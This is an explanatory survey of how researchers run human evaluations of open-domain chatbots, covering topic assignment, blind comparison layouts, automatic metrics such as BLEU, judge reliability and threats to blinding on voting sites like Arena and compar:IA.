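# Human evaluation of open-domain chatbots with assigned topics and blind comparison of several systems

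## What this kind of evaluation is and why it uses human judges

An open-domain chatbot is meant to converse about any subject, with no fixed task such as booking a table. In a human evaluation, researchers or companies recruit judges, who chat by text with several of these chatbots without knowing which is which and then rate or rank them. The organisers often choose the conversation topics.

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, ran a fairly typical version on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker was paid 99 cents in all for six conversations, each with a different unnamed chatbot. Before the first conversation, the worker typed in a topic, such as "Books", and marked whether they liked it, disliked it or had no strong feeling. The topic stayed on the screen during the chat,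 and if either side wandered off it, the worker pressed a button to record the change. After sending at least ten messages, the worker rated seven statements, among them "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting" and "The chatbot stays on topic". They rated each by marking a point on a line between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", which the researchers read as a number from 0 to 100. The worker then started again with the next chatbot. In another run of the same study, workers did not choose the topic and had to talk about a sentence shown at the start of each chat.

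An assigned topic is one that the judge has to discuss or pick from a short list, while a free topic is one that the judge thinks up. The comparison is blind because the judge does not know which system produced which text. Ratings, such as marks on a line, score one system at a time. Other studies use pairwise votes, where the judge chooses between two systems and can sometimes declare a tie. Votes can show differences that ratings miss. *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2017) describes five user studies at Amazon in which people rated three chatbots from 1 to 5. People gave several chatbots the same score but still had a clear order of preference among them.

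Ji and colleagues' evaluation was also live, since the judges took part in the conversations they rated. In a static evaluation, the judge scores a finished conversation or a single reply to a fixed opening. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, point out that static evaluation takes less time and labour, but they consider it less reliable. One problem is that somebody has to choose the excerpts. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, adds live chats to its static test because the way researchers build a static test set biases the result. The other problem is that some qualities only show over several turns. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), the account of a research competition, lists consistency, depth on a topic, adaptation to the user and recovery from mistakes.

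### Why there is no answer key

Software that books restaurant tables is easy to grade, at least in principle, because the customer either gets a table or doesn't. An open conversation has no such outcome to check. For some years, researchers graded chatbots by taking lines from large collections of human conversations and comparing the chatbot's reply to each line with the reply a person happened to give.

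The usual measure was BLEU, borrowed from machine translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of runs in the chatbot's reply that also occur in a human reply, called the reference. The score is BLEU-4 = b × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^¼, where Pₙ is the share for runs of n words and b lowers the score of replies that are too short. If any share is zero, the score is zero. ROUGE-L, from research on text summarisation, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

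Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example of how scoring a chatbot by word overlap with a reference reply can fail. One speaker wonders what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot that answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" has given a reasonable reply, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

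They then measured how often this matters. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department scored replies from 1 to 5, in conversations from Twitter and in technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, BLEU-4 had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On Ubuntu the correlation was 0.12, which chance could easily produce. Scores from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so the volunteers largely agreed on what a good reply was. Length also affected BLEU more than it affected the human scores. When a reply was much longer or shorter than the reference, the average score on the one-word version of BLEU fell from 0.17 to 0.10, while the average human score barely moved (2.66 against 2.57).

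Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that errors on single replies don't cancel out over a whole system. Scores based on word overlap could not reproduce the human ranking of even four sources of replies, one of which was a person.

Ji and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten systems (five designs, each with and without a made-up personality) and found negative correlations with the average human rating, -0.883 for BLEU-4 and -0.799 for ROUGE-L. People tended to like talking to a chatbot less the higher it scored on overlap. The likely reason is the mix of systems. The six that judges rated highest all select a sentence from a stock of existing ones, while the four rated lowest compose their replies word by word. A composed reply made of safe, common words will probably overlap more with any given reference than a selected sentence with some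 content in it. A different set of ten might therefore give a less extreme correlation, but there is little reason to expect a good one.

Measures that need no reference did better. FED uses a language model to estimate how likely the next line in the live chat transcript is to be something like "That's really interesting!" and how likely it is to be something like "That's really boring." The score is the difference between the two. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.590 with a medium-sized language model and 0.530 with a larger one. These results look promising but are uncertain because they cover only ten systems. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.59 runs from just below zero to about 0.89. USR, another measure that needs no reference, had a correlation of -0.230.

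Researchers now commonly use large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, as judges. These models can score far more conversations than people could read, and researchers usually check a sample of the scores against human ratings first. *MultiTalk* (2026) recommends using such a judge in place of people while developers are still revising a system. How well a model judge works depends on the question. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, a model matched the majority of five human experts in 89.3 per cent of cases, while the experts matched one another in only 77 to 88 per cent. In *ToolTurns* (2026), agreement between model and people was 0.68 on whether a task had succeeded and 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). For everyday small talk, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports correlations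 of only 0.34 on intention and 0.35 on style, from a small sample of 50. These last results are the weakest but also the most relevant, because casual conversation is what open-domain chatbots must do well. Even where a model judge does well, we know this only from comparing it with human ratings.

Researchers therefore still run large studies with human judges. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 systems. They used language models to flag lazy participants and to describe the conversations afterwards, but not to rank the systems.

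### Where the method comes from

This kind of evaluation descends from the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The Loebner Prize ran the test as a yearly contest from 1991 until 2019, at first with limited topics, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025). Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, thought the contest had no clear purpose and a design that ruled out any useful result. By the late 1990s the limit on topics had been removed, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. Later evaluations kept the text chat with a hidden partner but no longer asked judges to guess whether it was human. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that judges should assess the conversation, and that a contest in passing for human rewards plausible replies with little content. Two competitions in 2017 took this newer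 approach. In ConvAI1, the judge and the chatbot both received a paragraph from Wikipedia to discuss. The judge could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at the end scored the conversation from 1 to 5 for quality, breadth and engagement. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon connected people who had asked their Alexa device for a chat to a random, unnamed chatbot from one of the competing university teams. They talked aloud, then gave one to five stars for how they felt about speaking with it again. A year later, ConvAI2 had to discard its live ratings, and Ji and colleagues designed their crowdworker study partly in response. The newest form is the public voting site, such as Arena, where any visitor can chat, compare systems and vote.

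### Choices that can change the winner

ConvAI1 and the Alexa Prize both had people talk to chatbots whose identities were hidden, but otherwise they have little in common. Anyone who runs such an evaluation has to decide who sets the topic, how to present the systems, what to ask, whom to recruit as judges and how to combine their answers, and any of these decisions can change which system ranks first.

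Topic is the most obvious influence on the result. If one chatbot is good on films and another on politics, a list of film topics favours the first. Letting judges choose the topic doesn't solve the problem, because people drift towards certain kinds of talk. The live Meena chats opened with "Hi!" and gave the judge no instructions about the subject. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, sorted conversations from the Meena evaluation data by type and found that they were mainly small talk. A chatbot that was good at planning a trip or settling an argument would have had little chance to show it.

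Ji and colleagues' judges talked to the chatbots one at a time. Petrova and colleagues put two side by side and sent each of the judge's messages to both. They worried that in separate conversations, if one system gave a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, the judge would ask different things next, making the comparison unfair. But a shared message has to fit both conversations. A chatbot that is good at asking questions back may well win in separate conversations but lose in this arrangement, because the judge can't answer its question without sending the other chatbot an irrelevant message.

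Which chatbot wins also depends on the wording of the question. In Ji and colleagues' first run, a design called the Bi-Encoder Transformer had the best average over the seven statements. If they had asked only whether the chatbot kept repeating itself, the Key-Value Memory Network, which came fourth overall, would have won by a wide margin. A version of that design also came first on repetition in their other two runs, so this was not a fluke. In *HAL* (2026), judges decide which of two chatbots feels more human, and there is no reason to expect the same winner when judges are asked which was more useful.

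The choice of judges can change which system wins, even when everything else stays the same. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34. Among Americans aged 55 and over, it came fifth, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

The method of combining scores can also change which chatbot wins. Suppose one judge gives chatbot X 90 points and chatbot Y 10, and two others each give X 50 and Y 60. X wins easily on average points, 63 to 43, but Y wins two to one if each judge has one vote. Ji and colleagues' data contain a milder example. Of the two versions of their weakest design, the one without a personality was ahead on plain averages, 28.99 to 28.65, but fell behind once the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient judges. These versions were at the bottom of the table and the gap was too small to mean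 much, but the same reversal could happen at the top when scores are close.

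## How a conversation topic is chosen and given to the judge

Organisers can give judges one sentence to discuss, a short list of topics to pick from, a greeting and a role to play, a broad category, or no guidance. Tighter control makes the systems easier to compare, because judges discuss the same subjects with each one, but it makes the chats less like the ones people start on their own. Organisers must also decide whether to give the system the topic before the judge types anything.

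### One prescribed topic

In the run where Ji and colleagues set the topic, they used what they call an "ice-breaker". Half of their ten chatbots had a persona, a set of about five sentences describing an invented person, and the judge had to discuss one of these sentences, picked at random. The personas follow the format of the ConvAI2 competition. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) gives examples such as "I like to ski" and "I recently got a cat".

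A chatbot with a persona had the ice-breaker sentence in its input from the start, while a chatbot without one learned the topic only when the judge mentioned it. If the judge asked about the new cat, the first version could draw on its persona, but the second had to make up a cat or deny having one. Ji and colleagues describe this run as slightly easier because the system knows the topic, but only half their systems did. The ranking hardly changed from the run with free topics, but the design makes it difficult to tell whether a persona helps in general or only when the organisers take the topic from it.

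A prescribed topic can also come from outside the systems. *PLATO-2* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) compared a Chinese chatbot from Baidu with Microsoft's XiaoIce, using 50 topics from the most frequent subjects of a commercial chatbot, including travel, films and hobbies. Each conversation started from one topic and went on for 7 to 14 rounds, and crowdworkers then read and rated it. The researchers could reach XiaoIce only through a public social media platform, so it must have received the topic through what the person typed. *PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021) used the same method with 20 topics. Baidu's own annotation team held the conversations, and crowdworkers again rated them.

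For the English version of PLATO-2, the researchers let each chatbot talk to itself, starting from one of 200 questions that Vinyals and Le had used in 2015. They avoided opening with "Hi!" because such conversations tend to be short, with only greetings and shallow topics. Crowdworkers saw two systems' conversations from the same starting question side by side, so they could be asked which system had discussed the topic in more depth. PLATO-2 won 24 of these comparisons, Facebook's Blender won 8, and 18 were ties.

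The main drawback of a prescribed topic is that the judge may have nothing to say about it. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues report that the Wikipedia paragraphs in ConvAI1 did not engage everyone, and the organisers switched to personal interests the following year. A bored judge writes short, flat messages, which even a good chatbot will struggle to turn into a conversation. A small pool of topics also gives each one more weight in the test. If each topic gets equal use, a subject that happens to suit one system makes up 5 per cent of a test with 20 topics, but only 2 per cent of a test with 50.

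### A choice of two or three topics

A short list gives judges a better chance of finding something they can talk about, while the organisers still control the topic pool, the full set of subjects that can come up. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) wanted chatbots that could use facts from Wikipedia in conversation, so each topic in their pool had to have an article and be something people would naturally talk about. Picking articles at random would have met only the first requirement, because many Wikipedia articles cover subjects most judges have never heard of, such as particular villages or beetles.

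The topics came from Persona-Chat, the collection of personas that ConvAI2 also used. Crowdworkers had written about 1,000 personas for it, each with four or five sentences about a typical person's interests. A different group of people then linked each sentence to one or more Wikipedia pages where they could. For example, they linked "Ariel is my favorite princess" to the page for *The Little Mermaid*, but left "I am witty" without a link because it had no obvious match. The 4,000 to 5,000 sentences produced 1,431 topics.

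The researchers recorded which topics came from the same persona and offered two or three of these together. One persona is an artist with four children who recently got a cat, walks for exercise and loves *Game of Thrones*. A judge given topics from this persona might have had to choose between cats, walking and *Game of Thrones*. These topics are related only because one invented person likes them all, which is probably an advantage, since a judge who dislikes one may well like another.

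Pairs of crowdworkers were the first to use the pool, and their conversations served to train and test the chatbots. One of them, the "wizard", could see passages from Wikipedia, and the other played a curious learner. The wizard's instructions said that the two had just met and that "you are eager to discuss a topic with them". One of the two chose the topic and spoke first, and the subject could change naturally as they talked. The final data contain 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The other 66 candidate topics are missing, perhaps because nobody picked them. The average is about 16 conversations per topic, but popular topics get more when people can choose. The researchers also kept some topics out of training to test the chatbots on new ones.

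Judges then talked to the finished chatbots. They too chose from two or three topics, chatted for three to five turns and rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. The chatbot's input began with the chosen topic, such as "Kurt Cobain". The chatbots that could use Wikipedia also searched it before each reply, once with the topic and once with each of the last two messages, so the search still brought up articles for Cobain even if the conversation had moved on to guitar lessons.

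The arrangement is fair in that every system got the same topic label, and the label probably helped them stay on the subject. It is less realistic, because people don't start by giving a chatbot a title for the conversation. A system that does well with the label might do worse if it had to work out the subject from a vague first message.

A shared pool also doesn't guarantee that systems discuss the same topics. The judges had 546 conversations in total, roughly 110 with each of the four chatbots and with human partners for comparison. Most of the 1,365 topics in the pool can't have come up with every system. Comparing systems topic by topic would require a much smaller pool or many more conversations.

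### A greeting and a role to play

Some organisers fix only the first message and give the judge a character. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), the judge's first message was always "Hi!". The judge also got two persona sentences and had to speak as that person. The conversation ended after each side had written six messages. ConvAI2 gave both the judge and the chatbot a persona, and told judges to chat with and get to know their partner. Judges couldn't see the chatbot's persona, and later had to tell it apart from a random one.

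A role gives judges something to say. For example, a judge playing an artist with a new cat can talk about painting or the cat. But the conversations tend to stay shallow. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues call ConvAI2 "a meet-and-greet task" and note that a speaker can mention *Game of Thrones* without the other side needing to know anything about it. It is also odd to ask people how much they enjoyed a conversation in which they had to pretend to have somebody else's hobbies.

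When a conversation opens with a fixed "Hi!", the side that replies gets the first chance to choose the subject. In Smith and colleagues' study, the judge says "Hi!", so the chatbot can choose. In the live tests of Meena described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the chatbot said "Hi!" and the judge could then take the conversation anywhere. But when the researchers tested two rival chatbots, Mitsuku and XiaoIce, through their public apps, they had the human volunteers say "Hi!" to keep the first turn the same for all systems. This gave Mitsuku and XiaoIce a chance to suggest a subject first, which Meena did not have. It could have helped them if they opened with something they were good at, or hurt them if they opened with something dull.

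Smith and colleagues also found that replies to a greeting are a poor test. In one part of the study, judges chose between two possible replies at each turn. One comparison used a large and a small version of BlenderBot, with 2.7 billion and 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Judges preferred the large version's first reply only 26 per cent of the time, but its second reply 56 per cent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the large version did worse at first because it was much less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". They left the first reply out of their main comparison of methods.

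The fixed greeting can also make the chat awkward for judges. It was already on the screen when they started typing, and some greeted the chatbot again. Smith and colleagues treated this as a sign of carelessness and removed all of those judges' ratings, though some of them may just have been polite.

### A broad category

Another option is to give the judge a type of topic and let them choose the specific topic. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models. They were particularly interested in questions on which people disagree, and they asked each participant to have two conversations of each of three types. In the first type, participants had to talk about "something important to you or that represents your values", with work, religion, family, politics and culture as suggestions. In the second,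 they had to talk about "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country". The third type had no guidance.

Participants selected a conversation type and then wrote an opening message, which went to up to four models at once. Kirk and colleagues intended the type to guide participants' choice of subject, but otherwise tried to influence that choice as little as possible. The models had instructions to limit replies to 50 words. They apparently did not see the conversation type, so they had to infer the subject from the opening message, as they would in ordinary use.

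Categories help raise subjects that people might not bring up otherwise, and in this study they changed what participants talked about. They also allow for local differences that a fixed list would miss, since a question that divides people in one country may not interest people in another. However, two conversations in the same category may have almost nothing in common. Some participants also misunderstood the instructions or lost count of their conversations, so Kirk and colleagues released a balanced version of the data to correct for this.

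When organisers give judges a category, they learn which topics were discussed only after the conversations. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by similarity. The software found 22 topics, but 30 per cent of the messages didn't fit any of them, so it is hard to say exactly which subjects the evaluation covered.

### Free choice

Free choice comes closest to ordinary use, although judges may still need help getting started. In PRISM, the instruction for unguided conversations was "Ask, request or talk to the model about anything. It is up to you!" Ji and colleagues added a little more structure to their free-topic runs by telling judges before each conversation, "you should think of a topic to talk about with the ...". Judges typed in their topic, but the chatbot presumably didn't receive it, since Ji and colleagues considered the ice-breaker run easier because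 the system had the topic in that run.

In the first run, the judges who passed the quality checks liked 84 per cent of the topics they picked, disliked 9 per cent and were indifferent to 7 per cent. Having nothing to say is therefore less of a problem for judges, but the test includes few conversations in which the person is bored or annoyed by the subject. A chatbot in general use will have to deal with those too.

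Ratings are harder to compare when judges choose their own topics, because they rarely choose the same one. When two judges assessed the same set of chatbots, they picked the same topic for the same chatbot in only 5 per cent of conversations. If one talked about books and the other about football, some of the difference between their ratings will be due to the topic. A judge could also choose a new topic for each chatbot, and then even that judge's own ratings would not be directly comparable.

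Differences in topic don't systematically favor any chatbot in the ranking, because judges chose the topic without knowing which chatbot came next, and the order of the chatbots was random. These differences do add noise to the ratings, but the noise shrinks as the number of conversations grows. Each system in Ji and colleagues' first run had between 101 and 114 conversations after the quality checks, which is enough to average out much of this noise. However, more conversations won't help with topics that hardly anyone picks.

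### What organisers should report

Readers can only judge how far a result depends on the topics if they know how the organisers handled them. Five details matter most:

- **Where the pool came from.** Bao and colleagues took the topics for both PLATO studies from "a commercial chatbot" without saying which one. If it was one of the chatbots in the test, that chatbot may have had an advantage, because its developers had probably worked hardest on the subjects its users raised most.
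- **How topics were drawn from it.** It makes a difference whether every system gets every topic equally often, whether topics are drawn at random for each conversation, or whether judges pick them. If judges pick, organisers should publish how often each topic came up.
- **The exact wording.** Smith and colleagues point out that asking people to "get to know each other" leads to different conversations from asking them to "have a knowledgeable conversation". A summary such as "judges chatted freely" is not enough. Ji and colleagues reproduce the full instructions and the screens that judges saw.
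- **Whether the subject could change.** In Ji and colleagues' study, the button for recording a change opened a window that asked who had changed the subject and whether the chatbot seemed to like the old one. With such records, it is possible to tell a chatbot that discussed the assigned topic from one that escaped to something easier.
- **What each system received.** This includes the topic itself, any persona, any articles found with the topic, and who sent the first message. If some systems got more than others, as in the ice-breaker run, the organisers should say which.

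## How one judge talks to several hidden systems

Researchers use five main layouts for having one judge talk to several hidden systems. The layouts differ in how much the systems share, from only the judge and the instructions to every word of the conversation before the replies being compared. Sharing more makes two systems' replies easier to compare, but it also makes the conversation less like the one either system would have had alone.

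### Separate conversations, one after another

In Ji and colleagues' study, each judge talked to six hidden chatbots in shuffled order. Each conversation took about six and a half minutes, so all six took around 40 minutes. The judge, the instructions and the minimum length stay the same for every system, but the content can change as soon as the systems give different replies.

Suppose a judge tells two systems, X and Y, "I want to take up running, but I always give up." X asks what makes the judge give up, while Y offers a four-week training plan. The judge continues the two conversations separately, telling X that running is boring and asking Y whether two runs a week would be enough. X suggests finding a partner, and Y adjusts its plan. Both conversations are natural, but X now has to deal with motivation and Y with a timetable. If the judge rates Y higher, Y may be the better system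 or may just have had the easier question. Y deserves some credit for getting the easier question, since its own first reply led to it.

The judge's standards can drift too. Smith and colleagues warn that the first system people rate can influence the scores they give later ones. An average chatbot will probably look good after a terrible one. Shuffling the order stops any system from always having the best or worst place, so the effect evens out over many judges. The effect doesn't even out between studies, because each has its own mix of systems. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out in *ACUTE-EVAL* that researchers therefore have to retest older systems alongside every new one.

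### Two systems side by side with the same messages

Petrova and colleagues labelled their two systems "Model A" and "Model B" and gave judges a single text box for both. Judges had to complete at least three turns, each made up of a message and the replies to it, before they could compare the two systems. The median conversation had six turns.

In this layout, the would-be runner can send only one second message to both systems. "It's boring" answers X's question but doesn't respond to Y's plan. "Would two runs a week be enough?" suits Y but asks X about a timetable it never suggested. The judge could combine the two, but nobody would send that message to a single system. Both systems receive the same user messages, but the conversations still diverge because each system continues from its own earlier replies.

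This matters less if people rarely send a second message. The French government's public voting site, compar:IA, sends every follow-up question to both models. It had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that visitors asked a second question in only 22 per cent of conversations. After a single question, both systems have had the same input, so the comparison is fair, but it hardly tests conversation.

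Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the same two models answer follow-up messages until the visitor votes, and then new models replace them. The visitor can continue in the same chat. If the vote was a tie, each new model receives the previous reply on its side of the screen as context, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (LMArena is Arena's former name). A model can therefore win or lose a vote in a conversation that another model began. About 70 per cent of votes are the first in their session, so this can affect at most about 30 per cent of votes.

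A judge can also talk to the two systems side by side but send each one different messages. In *HAL*, judges had to exchange at least two turns with each of the two chatbots, apparently in separate chats. This setup lets the judge answer X's question and ask Y about the timetable, but the two conversations diverge again.

### Two candidate replies at each turn

In one of Smith and colleagues' tests, the judge chatted with what seemed to be a single partner. After each message, the judge saw two possible replies in random order, one from each of two systems. The judge picked the better one and wrote down why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

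Both systems now have the same history at every turn, including the earlier replies. If the runner picks Y's plan, the next question is about two runs a week, and X has to adjust a plan it didn't write. If the runner picks X's question, Y's plan disappears from the conversation. Each choice therefore compares two replies to the same history, but the whole conversation can't show whether X would repeat or contradict itself over ten turns, since some of the earlier replies came from Y.

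Judges may also like both replies or neither. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of handling this. In the first, judges always had to choose one reply. In the second, they marked every acceptable reply, and if they marked both or neither, software continued the conversation with one of the two at random. The third was the same, except that judges who rejected both replies had to write a better one.

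The four chatbots were built on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After the researchers removed careless work and all opening turns, 1,037 conversations remained, with 10,043 turns in total. The two-system tests compared a large chatbot trained on the Blended Skill Talk dataset with each of the other three. The table shows the percentage of turns in which judges chose the large chatbot, then the percentage in which they chose the other one. The last two columns show results from tests in which judges could choose both.

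| Rival | Choose one | All acceptable, random continuation | All acceptable, judge writes if none fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, trained on Topical-Chat | 62–38 | 58–48 | 58–46 |
| Same size, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 62–38 | 57–51 | 54–48 |
| Smaller, trained on Blended Skill Talk | 61–39 | 57–45 | 57–45 |

The gaps are much larger when judges have to choose one reply. The lead over the Wizard of Wikipedia chatbot is 24 points under this rule and only 6 under the others. A judge who finds two replies equally good still has to pick one, so a slight preference counts as a full win. Forced choice is therefore a poor way to measure how much two systems differ, but it needs fewer turns to show that they do. Liu and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a ten-point difference takes 196 turns with forced choice, compared with 667 when judges mark all acceptable replies.

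The forced-choice results come from only 20 or 21 conversations per pair, each with a different judge. Liu and colleagues counted every turn as separate evidence. In support of this, they found that winning one turn gave a system no consistent advantage in the next. But a few judges with strong tastes could still have a large effect on a sample this small.

Asking judges to write a reply was often worthwhile. In a sample of 33 replies that judges wrote, about 73 per cent were at least as good as the systems' replies. But some paid workers seem to have accepted bad replies to avoid writing their own. Volunteers would have less reason to do that.

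Liu and colleagues also showed judges replies from all four systems at once. One such test covers all six possible pairs and needs an estimated 445 turns, while six separate tests in which judges mark all acceptable replies would need about 4,000. But the judges became pickier, choosing each system in only 19 to 37 per cent of turns, and the gaps between systems shrank. When judges had only one reply to accept or reject, they accepted 83 to 94 per cent. The smallest chatbot came first in that test, although it had lost to the large one in all the two-system tests. Some judges may have accepted everything without reading it, which is hard to detect when there is only one reply to click on.

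### Several opening replies and one survivor

In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study, participants rated up to four opening replies, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. From the second turn on, participants rated two different replies to each message, both from that model.

The opening message allows a fair comparison because every model receives the same text before any of them has replied. Comparing four systems this way also takes little effort. After that, the participant can write naturally to a single partner and doesn't have to spend ten minutes with a chatbot they disliked from the start.

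The drawback is that the judge never sees how the losing models would have continued. If the runner prefers Y's plan, X drops out before anyone knows whether its question would have led to better advice. A model that starts slowly but follows up well will look worse than it is. Opening with a question isn't necessarily a disadvantage, though, since replies ending in a question mark tended to score higher in PRISM.

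The later ratings also can't be used to rank the systems, because they compare replies from the same model. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated replies. If every turn after the first had two replies, about 38,000 of the ratings, more than half, are of this kind. Developers can use them to train a model to give the better of its two answers, but they don't show whether the favourite model would have stayed the favourite after five turns. The average conversation had only 3.4 turns.

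### Finished conversations read by someone else

The fifth layout is a static evaluation. Li and colleagues showed readers two finished conversations side by side, one with each system, and asked them to choose between the systems. The human partners' messages were grey and the systems' messages were coloured, so that readers would concentrate on the systems.

Researchers can reuse an old chatbot's conversations when they compare it with a new one, so they don't need to find people to talk to the old one again. But the human partners vary. X may have talked to someone chatty and Y to someone who answered in single words, and showing the partner's words in grey doesn't undo a dull partner's effect on the chatbot's replies. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting about 100 conversations for most systems and showing each pair of conversations at most once. When they compared a system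 with itself, the result was close to 50–50, as it should be.

Results from this layout can also be reproduced. *LEGOEval* (2021) reports a repeat of an earlier comparison between BlenderBot and Meena. Readers preferred BlenderBot for a long conversation in 72 per cent of 114 comparisons, against 75 per cent in the original. They chose BlenderBot as sounding more human in 68 per cent, against 65 per cent in the original.

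In a cheaper version, each system talks to itself, as in the English test of PLATO-2. Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about these conversations because no person steers them. For example, X might answer its own question about running with a long, thoughtful reply that few people would type.

### How well readers can stand in for participants

A reader sees the same words as the participant but doesn't know what the participant wanted. Liu and colleagues had experts read 60 of the two-system conversations and mark the acceptable replies. The experts' agreement with the original participants was between 0.44 and 0.51, which the researchers call moderate.

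Readers also disagree. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The crowdworkers had to imagine being the person seeking a film, and rated 18 qualities from 1 to 5. After the researchers removed seven careless readers, each conversation had about five sets of ratings.

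Some readers were much stricter than others. A simple measure of whether readers gave the same score was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues then separated strictness from real differences between conversations. The reliability of an average over k readers is Rₖ = C / (C + (S + E) / k), where C is the variance between conversations, S is the variance between strict and lenient readers, and E is the remaining disagreement. If Rₖ were 1, the average would reflect only the conversation.

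One reader's ratings had a reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction and for the accuracy of the recommendations, but only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. With five readers, reliability rose to 0.69 for satisfaction and accuracy, and to 0.41 for humanness. The researchers count anything above 0.75 as good. By their formula, it would take about seven readers to reach that level for satisfaction and about 22 for humanness. Rapport was almost as hard to rate reliably as humanness, with a reliability of 0.47 for five readers. These low figures are a problem for evaluating open-domain chatbots, because rapport and a human manner matter more in casual conversation than in a search for a film.

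Many of the 18 ratings were also correlated. Readers who liked a conversation tended to rate it highly for accuracy, trust and ease of use alike, a pattern known as a halo effect. The 18 questions therefore yield much less than 18 separate pieces of information.

The study by Müller and colleagues has two limits. The recommenders were people, and readers might find it easier or harder to agree about chatbots. The study also measured agreement among readers, who could all agree and still be wrong about what the participant felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside readers' labels for the emotions in written posts with the writers' own labels, and agreement ranged from only 0 (chance) to 0.45. Posts aren't conversations, but there is little reason to think that readers of a chat would do much better.

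The layout is still useful for ranking systems, even though its reliability on single conversations is low, because researchers average over many conversations and random disagreement largely cancels out. This is probably why the BlenderBot result was so easy to repeat. Averaging doesn't help if readers consistently miss something that participants notice. For questions about rapport or enjoyment, it is safer to ask the person who had the conversation.

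### What weakens the blinding

All five layouts depend on judges not knowing which system is which. Arena shows the names after the vote, and any votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. Hiding the names isn't enough, because a model can still name itself in a reply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Arena discards the vote when this happens. This protects the ranking, but it also removes some conversations in which people ask a chatbot about itself, which is fairly natural in small talk.

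Visitors to compar:IA can choose which models take part. They don't see which model wrote which answer, but with only two candidates, a random guess is right half the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed French-language votes on the site and found that visitors had selected the pair in 19 per cent of the votes with a clear winner.

A system's style can also reveal its identity. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may recognise its usual phrases and prefer it out of habit. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) both found that replies alone can reveal which hidden model wrote them, and that dishonest voters could use this to move a model up or down the ranking. Sites can look for duplicate votes and unusual voting patterns, but a strict filter may also remove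 honest people with unusual tastes. Paid studies are less vulnerable because the organisers choose the judges and limit how often they take part.

Unreleased models are harder to recognise. Companies can test them on Arena under an anonymous label, but at least one of the two models in every comparison must be publicly available, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A voter may therefore know one model's style but not the other's.

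#### Speed

The speed of a reply can affect the vote even when the judge doesn't know which system wrote it. From March 2026, compar:IA sometimes reused stored answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same opening question, compar:IA randomly showed the visitor either a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or a stored one, which appeared almost at once. The median time was 4.3 seconds for new answers and 0.3 seconds for stored ones.

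Chen and colleagues used this draw as an experiment. For the same question, a stored answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a vote that had a clear winner. The 265 texts that received such votes in both forms won 57 per cent of the time when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once.

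The effect is large, but it may be smaller in ordinary conversation. Only repeated questions could bring up a stored answer, and the ten most common questions made up 62 per cent of the cases. Many were short, such as asking for the capital of France. But the penalty was at least as large for long answers, which suggests it isn't confined to trivia.

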